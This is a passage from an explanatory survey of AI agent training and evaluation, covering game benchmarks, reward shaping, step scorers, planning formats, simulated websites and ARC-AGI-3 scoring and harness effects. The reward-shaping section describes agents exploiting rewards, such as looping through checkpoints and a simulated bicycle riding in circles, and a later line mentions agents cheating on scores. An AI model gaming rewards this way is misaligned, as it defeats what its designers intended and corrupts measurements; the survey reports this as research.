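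There is much weaker evidence that these skills carry over to larger games. Rada and Lisý tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2, which were perfect or nearly so on Nim and tic-tac-toe, on Connect Four, in which players drop discs into a grid to line up four. All three won every game against an opponent that moved at random, but each lost all ten games against a program that evaluates moves by playing out random games. They lasted about ten moves on average, although perfect play would take at least 20 moves per player. Ten games per model is a small sample, but 30 losses in 30 games are hard to attribute to chance.

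Chai, Peng and Xiong (2026), in *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game*, found a similar weakness in Chinese chess. They collected 119 endgame positions in which one side can force checkmate and had 12 models play them out against a strong chess program. The models chose the program's preferred first move in 26.1% of attempts but won only 13.9% of the games they began with it. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, won 22.1% of all its games. Average success fell from 11.1% when mate took five moves, counting both sides, to 1.8% when it took eleven. On a one-round test of the first move alone, the two best models would have scored two to five times as high as they did by playing the games out.

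Failure at such games doesn't imply failure elsewhere, though. GPT-5.4 lost every Connect Four game against the stronger program, yet OpenAI reported that it completed 92.8% of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web. Gao and colleagues suggest that an agent that can't keep track of a Rubik's Cube is unlikely to cope with more complex physical environments, but that doesn't follow, because most people can't solve the cube either and can still cook in a kitchen.

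## Guiding agents where no best strategy is known

On ordinary websites and in code bases, agents don't get exact hints like those in LUMINA. If an agent gets an expense claim wrong after fifty steps, the grader reports only that the task failed. The cause could be a wrong date at step 9 or a wrong menu at step 31. Researchers call the difficulty of tracing a result to the actions that caused it the credit assignment problem. It makes agents harder to train, because training has to make good actions more likely and bad ones less likely.

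### Copying people

One substitute is to record people doing a task and train a model to produce the same actions from the same pages, as Deng and colleagues did with Mind2Web's demonstrations. This takes human time for every new kind of task, and a recording shows only one of many possible routes. The second problem affected Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025) when they collected examples of bad actions for *Web-Shepherd*. They had several models propose actions for each recorded page and labelled those that differed from the human's as bad. But some different actions are just as good, such as typing "Sony Camera" into a search box instead of clicking on the box first. They used rules to filter out such cases, though the rules probably miss some.

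The agent also learns only from pages that a competent person reached. After its first mistake, it may be on a page unlike any in its training data, where another mistake is more likely. The course notes *Inverse RL* describe a remedy called DAgger, in which the agent acts and an expert then says what to do on the pages the agent reached. This requires an expert to be available throughout training.

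Training on examples of recovery is an alternative that takes fewer resources. *WebSynthesis* (Gao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) trained a small Qwen model on successful trajectories and on others in which the agent takes a wrong step, notices and goes back. On 134 WebArena tasks, the model completed 8 after training on successes alone and 13 after training on both. With only the recovery examples it completed 2, because it kept going back too soon. The gain of five tasks is small but in the expected direction.

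### Rewarding only the result

An agent can also practise by trial and error, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. This needs only a grader for the result. In a common training method called GRPO, the agent attempts a task several times, and each attempt $i$ gets a score that compares its reward with the group's mean $\bar{r}$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

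If one attempt in eight succeeds, it scores +2.65 and the other seven score −0.38 each. Training then makes every action in the successful attempt more likely, including unnecessary ones, and every action in the failed attempts less likely, including correct ones. These errors tend to average out over many attempts, because good actions appear more often in successful attempts.

If an agent attempts a task eight times and fails each time, every attempt scores zero and the agent learns nothing from them. An agent with a 2% chance of success on each attempt will fail all eight 85% of the time. *ARBOR* (2026), a paper on training agents that search the web, points out that feedback on individual steps is the only way to tell such attempts apart.

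Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, found that weak agents gain little from this kind of practice. They trained three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters by trial and error on WebArena's sites. The models completed 4.8% to 7.3% of the tasks, the same range as models trained only on recorded trajectories.

If the verdict at the end is wrong, as it can be with WebArena's original keyword checks, training may also reward a failed attempt.

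### Partial credit and the shaping theorem

Designers can give the agent more to learn from by rewarding checkpoints. For a task such as finding the cheapest flight, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests a reward of 1 for reaching the right final page, 0.3 for reaching an intermediate goal, such as the flight search page, and a penalty of 0.01 per action. If every visit to the search page earns the 0.3, the agent can keep leaving the page and returning. Each round trip takes two actions and earns 0.28 after penalties, so 15 of them in a 30-step budget earn 4.2, far more than finding the flight.

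Agents do exploit rewards like this. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) cite a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles around the starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds the following reward whenever the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$:

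$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 by which rewards shrink for each step of delay. With this extra reward, the optimal strategies are exactly the same as without it. To see why, add up the extra rewards over a run of $T$ steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The agent gains each intermediate potential when it enters a state and loses it when it leaves. If the potential at the end is zero, the total added reward depends only on the starting state, so it favors no route over another. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the rewards, apart from multiplying them all by a positive number, can make a worse strategy look best unless the designer knows more about the environment.

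Klassen illustrates this with a bicycle on a line of four positions, with the goal just beyond the last. Each move costs 1, except the move into the goal, which earns 100. A designer could add a bonus of 3 for each of the three earlier moves towards the goal. The designer could instead give the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal 9, so that a move forward between positions gains 3 and a move back loses 3. The table gives total rewards from the first position, without discounting.

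| Route | Original reward | With the bonus | With potentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| One extra trip back and forth | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| 100 extra trips back and forth | −103 | 206 | −94 |

With the bonus, the agent scores higher the longer it delays finishing. With potentials, every route that reaches the goal gains 9, so their ranking stays the same. The goal's potential doesn't have to be zero here because every route in the table ends there.

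That condition is easy to break on websites, where a run can end with the task half done. Zhang and colleagues repaired faulty generated websites and trained agents on them with a reward of 1 for success plus half of any change in a progress score. The progress score is the weighted share of checkpoints that the site's database and session records confirm. An agent that stops with 80% progress keeps 0.4. Ignoring step costs, a 20% chance of success with no progress otherwise is worth only 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3, so the agent would choose a sure 80% with no hope of finishing over that gamble.

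The progress score seems to have worked well in practice. Runs that ended with a score around 0.7 succeeded about 70% of the time, and agents trained with it completed 58.7% of tasks on new generated sites, compared with 42.6% for agents rewarded only at the end. Two alternatives overestimated progress. A score for visible activity, such as clicks and typing, was high in many failed runs, and a language model acting as judge gave credit for pages that looked right even when the database behind them was wrong. But the progress score relies on database access, which most websites do not give outsiders, and somebody has to choose checkpoints that every good route passes through.

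The theorem does not specify which potentials to choose. Klassen notes that the ideal potential of a state is the reward that an optimal strategy would earn from there, which nobody knows for a website. Designers can use a rough estimate instead, such as the negative of the distance to the goal. Wiewiora (2011) proved that, for several learning methods, potential-based rewards have the same effect as using the potentials as the learner's initial estimates of how good each action is. A poor guess can therefore slow learning without changing which strategy is best.

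### Models that score single steps

Another approach is to train a process reward model, which scores each action. The labels to train it on are hard to get. A tester could restart the agent from each step of a run and count how often it goes on to succeed. With eight restarts per step, a fifty-step run would need 400 more runs, and the tester would have to restore the site to its earlier state each time. ARBOR calls the cost prohibitive for agents that use paid search services.

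If the final answer is known, a scorer can work backwards from it to judge each step. *ABSeeker* (2026) does this for questions that require long web searches. It works out the clues that lead to the answer, starts each step with a score of 1, and adds or subtracts points according to how the agent handled those clues. In one 64-step run, the agent earned 1.8 at step 22 for linking ceramides to the skincare brand CeraVe. It earned 0.2 at step 56, where it dropped CeraVe for an incorrect candidate, and zero for its wrong final answer. These scores show a trainer where the search went wrong, but only for questions whose answer someone has already traced.

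Kim and colleagues built their scorer for websites, which is also called Web-Shepherd, from 40,000 pairs of better and worse actions. It first turns the user's request into a checklist of subgoals, usually three to five. For each proposed action, it writes a short assessment and estimates whether each subgoal is met ("Yes"), under way ("In Progress") or neither. With $L$ subgoals, the score is

$$r = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \left[ P_l(\text{Yes}) + 0.5\, P_l(\text{In Progress}) \right]$$

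If a request has three subgoals, and one is certainly met, one is certainly under way and one has not started, the score is (1 + 0.5 + 0) / 3 = 0.5.

At each step, the agent proposes five actions and the harness carries out the one with the highest score. Kim and colleagues judge actions before they happen because some can't be undone. An agent can write eight solutions to a mathematics problem and keep the best, but it can't buy eight non-refundable plane tickets and do the same. They tested the scorer on a 165-task selection from WebArena:

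| Model proposing actions | No scorer | GPT-4o-mini as scorer | Web-Shepherd as scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.6% | 24.2% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.5% | 26.7% | 39.4% |

A weak scorer can hurt performance, as GPT-4o-mini did when it judged the stronger GPT-4o. The gain from Web-Shepherd is fairly convincing for GPT-4o-mini, which completed 18 more tasks, and less so for GPT-4o, which completed 13 more. Both are 2024 models, so the size of the gain may not carry over to current ones.

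The scorer made three main kinds of mistake. It gave low scores to actions that would have helped a step later, such as scrolling down to the information the agent needed. It misread the current page and rewarded needless repetition. It also added checklist items that were impossible on the site, such as using a filter that didn't exist.

Newer scorers try to work without a checklist. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *WebArbiter* that checklists stop working when a page's layout or wording changes. Their model writes a comparison of the possible actions and then picks one. Agents using it scored up to 7.2 points higher on the same WebArena selection than agents using the best earlier scorer. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) points out that developers had not tried several earlier step-scoring methods for search agents on questions that take dozens of searches, where the scores should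 matter most.

### Plans in four formats

A plan guides the agent before its first action. Making one requires a model that can propose a sensible route, but no labelled steps. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues, May 2026) uses a framework called PlanAhead to test whether the plan's format makes a difference.

A simple agent without a separate planner first attempted 381 WebArena tasks, with five different models and five attempts per model. The main experiment used only the hard tasks, the 158 on which all 25 attempts failed. A planner model wrote a plan from the instruction and a screenshot of the first page, and an executor model had up to 30 actions to carry it out. The plan could be a numbered list of subgoals, a checklist of requirements, pseudocode (an informal sketch of a program) or a prose narrative. GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Gemini 2.5 Flash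 served in both roles, in all nine pairings, with five runs per task.

Zambrano and colleagues express the success rate as the achievement rate times consistency. The achievement rate is the share of tasks that the agent solved at least once in five runs, and consistency is the agent's success rate across its runs on those tasks. The table lists the achievement rate, then consistency.

| Planner and executor | Subgoals | Checklist | Pseudocode | Narrative |
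|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini for both | 5.1% / 42% | 4.4% / 35% | 4.4% / 34% | 5.1% / 75% |
| Qwen for both | 2.5% / 85% | 5.1% / 75% | 3.2% / 80% | 3.8% / 63% |
| Gemini for both | 5.7% / 53% | 7.6% / 58% | 8.2% / 43% | 7.6% / 73% |
| GPT-4.1-mini plans, Gemini executes | 10.7% / 47% | 8.9% / 44% | 7.0% / 53% | 9.5% / 43% |

The best format depended on the model. GPT-4.1-mini was far more consistent when it used its own narrative plans, while Qwen solved the most tasks with checklists, whichever model had written them. No format was clearly best for Gemini. Zambrano and colleagues name the last row as the strongest pairing because of its 10.7% achievement rate with subgoals. But its success rate with subgoals was 5.0%, slightly below the 5.5% that Gemini reached with its own narrative plans.

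These differences are small. One task is worth 0.6 points, so Qwen's lead with checklists over subgoals is eight tasks to four. All three planners did better with checklists, which makes that result more believable than the others.

The paper also concludes that planning made unachievable tasks achievable, which is less certain. An agent that solves a task 3% of the time has a 47% chance of failing it 25 times in a row, so some of the hard tasks probably seemed unachievable only by chance. Running the agent again without a plan would have measured this effect. Across all set-ups, agents solved 45 of the 158 tasks at least once, but they had 195 attempts at each.

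A plan written from the first page also can't take account of what later pages reveal. In a comparison run, Gemini rewrote its plan at every step. It solved 9.5% of the tasks at least once, more than with any fixed plan it wrote, but its consistency was only 39%. Agents that replanned this way often got stuck in loops or marked unfinished subtasks as done.

### Searching in a model of the site

A chess program tries out moves in its memory before making one. A web agent could do the same if it could undo its actions, but real sites often don't allow that, and searching is expensive even where they do. Kim and colleagues put the cost of a tree search with GPT-4o over all 812 WebArena tasks at about $14,000.

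Gao and colleagues therefore trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict the next page, as text, from the current page and an action. The agent then explores these imagined pages. At each point it proposes at least three actions, the model predicts where they lead, and GPT-4 scores the results. To choose which branch $C$ to explore next, the search adds a bonus for branches that it has rarely visited:

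$$U_C = v_C + \epsilon \sqrt{\frac{\ln n_P}{n_C}}$$

Here $v_C$ is the branch's average score, $n_C$ is the number of visits to it, $n_P$ is the number of visits to the point where it starts, and $\epsilon$ sets the size of the bonus. Suppose that, after ten visits, one branch has an average score of 0.6 from eight visits and another has 0.5 from two. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, their values are 0.87 and 1.04, so the search tries the second branch again. The agent trains on high-scoring routes and on detours from which it recovers.

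The accuracy of the predicted pages limits how well the search can work. Gao and colleagues warn that prediction errors compound over several steps, and that websites are too varied and changeable for a stable model. Their system stores each predicted page under its web address and reuses it whenever the agent returns. This keeps pages consistent, but a shopping cart could look the same after the agent adds an item.

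### Training results and unseen sites

After this training, the small Qwen model completed 20 of the 134 WebArena tasks (14.9%), up from 3 (2.2%). Part of the gain came from about 15,000 extra exercises in reading web pages. GPT-4 also completed 20 of 134 tasks on the same four sites, judging by its scores on each site. Gao and colleagues report that the Qwen model beat GPT-4, but the 13.6% they compare it with includes map tasks that the Qwen model did not attempt.

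Chen and colleagues went further with DreamGym, training agents entirely on simulated websites. One model simulates the website by predicting each new page, and it also judges whether the agent has succeeded. The same model writes new practice tasks based on those the agent completes about half the time, because the agent can learn the most from these. On WebArena, agents trained this way scored between 9.1% and 14.5%, roughly twice as much as agents trained on the real copies of the sites. The paper's text gives success rates above 30%, but the highest rate in its results table is 14.5%.

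In WebShop, a simulated online shop, agents trained only on imagined pages did about as well (58–68%) as agents trained on 80,000 steps in the shop itself (60–68%). Adding 5,000 steps in the shop after the imagined practice raised the range to 64–75%.

| System | Where the training data came from | Comparison | With the method | Were WebArena's sites new to it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebSynthesis | Imagined WebArena pages | 2.2%, untrained | 14.9% | No |
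| DreamGym, Llama-3.2-3B | Imagined WebArena pages | 6.7%, trained on the real copies | 14.5% | No |
| Zhang and colleagues' agent | Repaired generated sites | 12.4%, trained on unrepaired sites | 18.6% | Yes |
| Web-Shepherd with GPT-4o-mini | Recordings on real websites | 23.6%, no scorer | 34.6% | Yes |

The rows use different selections of tasks, so only the two scores within a row are comparable.

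WebSynthesis and DreamGym learned to imitate WebArena from WebArena's own pages, so their scores do not show how the agents would do on other sites. Zhang and colleagues' result is better evidence of that, because their agent had practised only on generated sites and got no further training before the test. It has fewer than 10 million parameters, yet it did slightly better than GPT-4 (15.3%) when both worked from a text version of the page. Its gains were larger on WebShop (from 29.6% to 43.8%) and on a set of small browser exercises called MiniWoB++ (from 38.9% to 55.4%), which are more like the generated sites.

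Skills carried over less well as the environments became less alike. In DreamGym, an agent trained on WebShop tasks did better on WebArena than models trained on recordings from WebArena itself, though those models scored only 5.5% to 7.3%. Performance dropped sharply when agents moved from web tasks to ALFWorld, a simulated household. Practice on small TextWorld games carried over only partly to larger ones. All the agents in these experiments were small or old models that scored far below the best WebArena agents, which reach roughly 75%, so the results do not show whether the same training would help a leading model on a site it has never seen.

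## ARC-AGI-3: human action counts as the standard

Graders can compute the best move in Nim, but not in a game whose rules the player has yet to discover. For ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small games, the ARC Prize Foundation instead counts the actions people need to finish each level and scores agents against that number.

### Games without instructions

The games are turn-based, so nothing moves while the player thinks. Each turn, the player sees the current 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells, sometimes with a short animation, and takes one action. The player gets no instructions on what each action does or what counts as winning. In the game LS20, for example, the player carries a symbol around a map and has to change it at certain places until it matches a target. The player also has to work out that energy runs down and that each refuelling station works only once.

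The foundation wanted the games to test four abilities: exploring, building a model of how the game works, identifying the goal, and planning a route to it. It left out words, numbers and cultural symbols such as green for "go", so that knowledge from outside the game would help as little as possible.

The 135 games form three sets. Anyone can play the 25 public games, which are easier and serve as a demonstration. The foundation bases its official scores on 55 semi-private games. Some of these could leak, because the foundation sends them to models through their developers' services. It keeps another 55 fully private for its prize competition. Many mechanics in the private games don't appear in the public ones, which limits the benefit of practising on the public set.

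To calibrate the games, the foundation paid 486 members of the public $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. Each participant had one attempt at each game, with a limit of 20 to 30 minutes. About ten people tried each candidate game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished it. The foundation tested 414 candidate games to get its 135.

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) puts the human score at 100%. This means people can finish every game, not that a typical person does. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for each public game, which total 145 finishes in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried the game R11L finished it, but only two of 14 finished BP35.

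### The scoring formula

The score has the name relative human action efficiency, or RHAE. If people need $h_l$ actions for level $l$ and the agent uses $a_l$, the agent's efficiency $r_l$ and its score $S_l$ for that level are

$$r_l = \frac{h_l}{a_l}, \qquad S_l = \min\left(r_l^2,\ 1.15\right)$$

Only actions that affect the game count, so an agent can think or run calculations for any length of time between moves. Squaring the ratio increases the penalty for trial and error, so an agent that needs twice as many actions as people scores 25% instead of 50%. The cap prevents one lucky shortcut from dominating the result. An unfinished level scores zero.

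The score for a game with $n$ levels is a weighted average in which each level's number is its weight, because early levels are easy and an agent may pass them by chance. The game score also can't exceed the weighted share of the $k$ levels that the agent finished:

$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\, S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

Suppose a game has five levels, people need 10 actions for each, and the agent fails the last one.

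| Level | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100% | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 25% | 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 40 | 6.25% | 3 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 10 | 100% | 4 | 4.00 |
| 5 | Not finished | 0% | 5 | 0.00 |

The weighted scores add up to 5.69 out of 15, or 37.9%. Because the agent finished only four of the five levels, an all-or-nothing grader like WebArena's would have given it zero. However efficiently it had played those four levels, it could not have scored above 10/15, or 66.7%. In official tests, the foundation stops an agent that uses five times the human number of actions on a level, so any finished level scores at least 4%.

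An agent can score 100% without beating people on every level. If it finishes levels 2 to 5 in nine actions each, it earns the maximum of 115% on each of them. It can then take 20 actions on the first level and still score 100%, because its average before the limit is 109%.

The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the cap before squaring, which would allow a level score of up to 132%, but the paper's text and the current documentation both set the maximum at 115%.

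### Why a human median stands in for the best strategy

The foundation also estimates the fewest actions in which a player who already understands a game could finish it. That would be an unfair standard for a newcomer, who has to use actions to find out what the buttons do. A fair optimum would be the best strategy for a player who doesn't know the rules, but this depends on which rules the player should consider likely, and nobody can list all the rules a game might have. The foundation therefore uses people's first attempts, which include the actions they take to explore.

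At launch, the standard for each level was the action count of the second-best of the ten or so players, and a level score could not exceed 100%. On 14 April 2026, the foundation changed the standard to the median action count among players who finished the level and raised the cap to 115%. The old standard rewarded luck, because in at least one level an unlucky early choice could put the lowest action count out of reach. Under the old cap, a player could beat the standard on nearly every level and still score below 100% because of one weak level.

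Scores published at launch therefore differ from current ones. The launch announcement gave frontier AI 0.26%, while the April version of the foundation's paper gives Claude Opus 4.6 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. The rule change affects the scores of better agents more. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same recorded runs of the Arcgentica agent score 36.1% under an earlier version of the rules and 39.0% under the current one.

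Taking the median of only the people who finished a level sets a higher standard than taking the median of everyone who tried. In *momom2's Shortform*, a forum post, momom2 objects that this builds in a human score of 100%, since people who gave up don't count. OpenAI estimated from the foundation's logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. The standard for late levels also depends on very few people. Only two players reached the end of BP35, and with an even number of players the slower of the middle two sets the standard, so one person's run set it for the final level, which carries the most weight.

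The post also describes the metric as nearly a binary measure of whether an agent matches the best human. That was reasonable when every model scored below 1%, but scores have since covered almost the whole range from 1% to 100%.

### From under 1% to full marks

Scores stayed near zero through the spring, with GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.18%, and then rose quickly. The dates below, all in 2026, and most of the scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*. The scores are for the semi-private games.

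| Date | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | Standard |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Standard |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Standard |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | – |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | – |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% | – |
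| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | Provider Adapter |

The list of results doesn't give the harness for the three scores marked with a dash. They are probably Provider Adapter scores, because the list uses the adapter score for GPT-6. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% also came from an adapter.

Smaller models are still far behind. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8% in October. In the foundation's competition, where entrants run open models without internet access on a single graphics card, the first milestone winner scored 1.2%, but by December the winning team, Tufa Labs, had reached 72.6%.

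### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

The two harnesses differ mainly in what they keep from earlier turns. The Standard harness sends back earlier screens and the model's visible replies, but not its private reasoning. Its prompt invites the model to write down anything it may need later. When the conversation passes 175,000 characters, the harness drops the oldest turns. A screen has 4,096 cells and takes about one character per cell, so the model can look back over roughly 40 screens, while a late level can take a person 50 actions. The Provider Adapter uses each developer's own conversation format, which keeps the private reasoning and replaces old turns with a summary.

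ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's scores in both harnesses at each setting for how much the model reasons:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning hardly matters with the adapter, but it matters a great deal in the Standard harness. Oddly, Astra did better there with no reasoning than with a little, possibly because a model without private reasoning writes more of its thinking into the visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps.

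The adapter's best run was also cheaper, at $18,817 compared with $26,098 for the best Standard run. That is still about $340 per game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game before bonuses.

News reports often compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but the two scores come from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives the like-for-like scores as 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol, and acknowledges that TNW's earlier coverage also mixed the harnesses.

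Allowing the adapter was a change of policy. In March the foundation said it would report official scores without any special harness. A harness built at Duke University had raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another, and the foundation concluded that scores from such harnesses partly reflect their designers' knowledge of the games. In July, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepted general settings that any customer can use. The foundation now publishes both scores.

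### Action efficiency as the expected dividing line

The foundation had expected agents to keep needing more actions than people even after they learned to finish the games, and its early evidence supported this. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) reports on a competition with six trial games. The winner, a program called StochasticGoose, learned which actions change the screen and then tried those more often. It finished 18 levels in 255,964 actions, or about 14,000 per level. The preview described action efficiency as a clear divide between people and AI.

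Astra was an exception. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, it used fewer actions than the human median on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation now describes a more all-or-nothing pattern, in which a leading model that understands a game's mechanics usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

The comparison probably favors Astra somewhat. The testers earned money for finishing games but not for saving actions, and pressing a button to see what happens is often quicker than thinking about it. Astra could reason at length before each move. The result is good evidence that Astra can learn a game from fewer observations than people normally use, but it doesn't measure speed or cost.

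The replays suggest how Astra managed with so few actions. It recorded the state of the game in its notes, using its own shorthand. One plan, for a game with mechanisms that extend and retract, reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are colours. In a separate test with the PRO-LONG harness, which let it run code, Astra wrote a maze solver for the game TU93, then added programs for combat and for guards that move, and checked their predictions against the screen. The human testers had no such tools, so the foundation treats that test as a measure of the model and its tools together.

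The foundation concluded that Astra was a step change and had met the benchmark's goal, but declined to call it artificial general intelligence (AGI). It had said when it launched the benchmark that a full score would not prove AGI. It named two limits of the test: the scope and format are narrow, and every game has deterministic rules and a fixed goal. A correct plan in ARC-AGI-3 therefore stays correct while the agent carries it out, whereas on a restaurant's booking page another customer can take the table between two clicks, and a user's request may be vague or change halfway.

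### Planning, memory or both

The same model scored 62.7% and 99.9%, so a large part of an ARC-AGI-3 score can depend on what the harness lets the model remember. OpenAI had found a similar effect before Astra. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that keeping the private reasoning and summarising old turns raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to a sixth. Without its earlier reasoning, the model had to work out the game again before every move.

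Forgetting does more harm in these games than in many other tasks. Lencevicius (2026), in *When the harness decides success*, tested the effect of forgetting with artificial tasks in which a model learns a fact early and needs it much later to choose among ten options. The harness dropped old turns, so the fact was gone by then. GPT-6 Luna, a small model, chose correctly in all 200 tasks when it could look the fact up again, but in only 15 of 200 when it couldn't. An agent that forgets a rule in ARC-AGI-3 can sometimes rediscover it by experiment, but each experiment uses actions and lowers the score.

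Lencevicius then tested which part of the adapter helps by having Gemini 3.8 Flash play four public games in four set-ups, with one counted run of each.

| What the harness keeps | FT09 | SB26 | R11L | CD82 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent turns, with an invitation to take notes (Standard) | 18.1 | 5.4 | 6.5 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| Summary of old turns, with the invitation | 100 | 100 | 11.2 | 41.1 | 63.1 |
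| Summary of old turns, without the invitation | 18.1 | 100 | 14.3 | 13.0 | 36.3 |
| Summary and private reasoning (Provider Adapter) | 100 | 100 | 14.3 | 73.0 | 71.8 |

Summarising old turns instead of dropping them recovered most of the gap, and one sentence in the prompt inviting the model to write down what it wants to remember seemed to matter a good deal. The exact shares are unreliable. Two runs of FT09 in the Standard harness scored 58.2 and 18.1, and the third row's mean would be 49.7 if Lencevicius had counted an earlier run of the same game. He also chose games in which the adapter was already known to help.

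Better memory didn't help with R11L, the game that all ten human testers finished. An agent that finishes the first two of the game's six levels at human efficiency scores 14.3%, and no set-up got the model further.

Other comparisons hold the harness fixed and change the model. In the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, less than two months apart. Memory may contribute to this gap too, since Astra may take better notes. But the spring models also failed in ways that have little to do with forgetting. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes Opus 4.7 playing CD82, in which the player turns a bucket and dips it to paint a picture. By the sixth move, Opus had seen what both buttons did, but it never combined them into a plan for reaching the goal, even though those moves were still in its history.

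*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) argues that agents fail because they misread the grid, and rarely because they plan badly. Banwait gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of LS20 in several forms. Given the screen as rows of numbers, the model failed after 200 to 300 actions. Given a picture, it finished in 12 to 24. When it also had a description of the layout and could write programs, it finished in six, compared with about ten for people. This was a single trial on one easy level. Fox and colleagues also gave their agents the screen as text, and Claude Fable 5 still reached 97.4% on the public games, counting the better of two runs. Misreading the grid may therefore hold back weaker models, but it doesn't stop the strongest ones.

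The clearest evidence about planning comes from *Schema* by Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026). In their harness, the agent writes a program that predicts what each action will do, checks it against everything that has happened so far, and uses it to search for a short route to the goal. They removed one part of the harness at a time and tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten public games that take people the most actions.

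| Version of the harness | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| Without checks against past moves | 62.3% |
| Without the search for a route | 59.2% |
| Rules written in prose instead of as a program | 58.8% |
| Without stopping when a prediction fails | 52.4% |

On one level of LS20, the version without search had a program that correctly predicted all 252 moves it had seen, so it had not forgotten or misunderstood the rules. It still took 233 actions to finish the level, compared with 65 for the complete version, because the model had to work out the route itself. Planning therefore matters separately from knowing the rules, at least for this model on long games. Removing the automatic stop hurt performance most. Without it, the agent continued with plans that the game had already contradicted, and these moves made up 58% of its actions.

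Practice may also explain some of the rise. The semi-private games are secret, but the format has been public since March, and a developer could generate thousands of similar games and train a model on them. The foundation believes this happened, by accident or on purpose, with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Zeng and colleagues note that models whose training data predate the release of ARC-AGI-3 have scored at most 30% in the basic harness. Newer models are also more capable in general, so these scores can't separate the effect of practice from that of better reasoning.

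## What an agent's score depends on besides the model

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in one harness and 99.9% in another. Gaps that large are rare, but leading models are often only a few points apart. A different harness, a lucky run, a faulty grader or cheating by the agent can each change a score by more than that.

### Harness, settings and step budget

Comparing two models fairly means running both in the same harness, and until recently few testers did. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, reviewed earlier results on nine agent benchmarks and found only two on which anyone had run four or more of the models they were interested in with the same harness. They then ran nine models themselves on nine benchmarks covering web navigation, coding, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. The models date from 2025 or shortly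 before, so the scores are out of date, but the effects of the harness are still informative.

On Online-Mind2Web, Claude models scored higher with the Browser Use harness, and OpenAI's models scored higher with the SeeAct harness. GPT-5 scored 32.0% with Browser Use, ten points below its SeeAct score, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored about 40% or more with Browser Use. A tester who used only Browser Use would conclude that Claude Sonnet 4 was at least eight points better, but one who used only SeeAct might rank GPT-5 higher. Cost varied even more. Running the benchmark cost $171 for GPT-5 with SeeAct and $1,577 for Claude Sonnet 4 with Browser Use, although their scores were only about two points apart.

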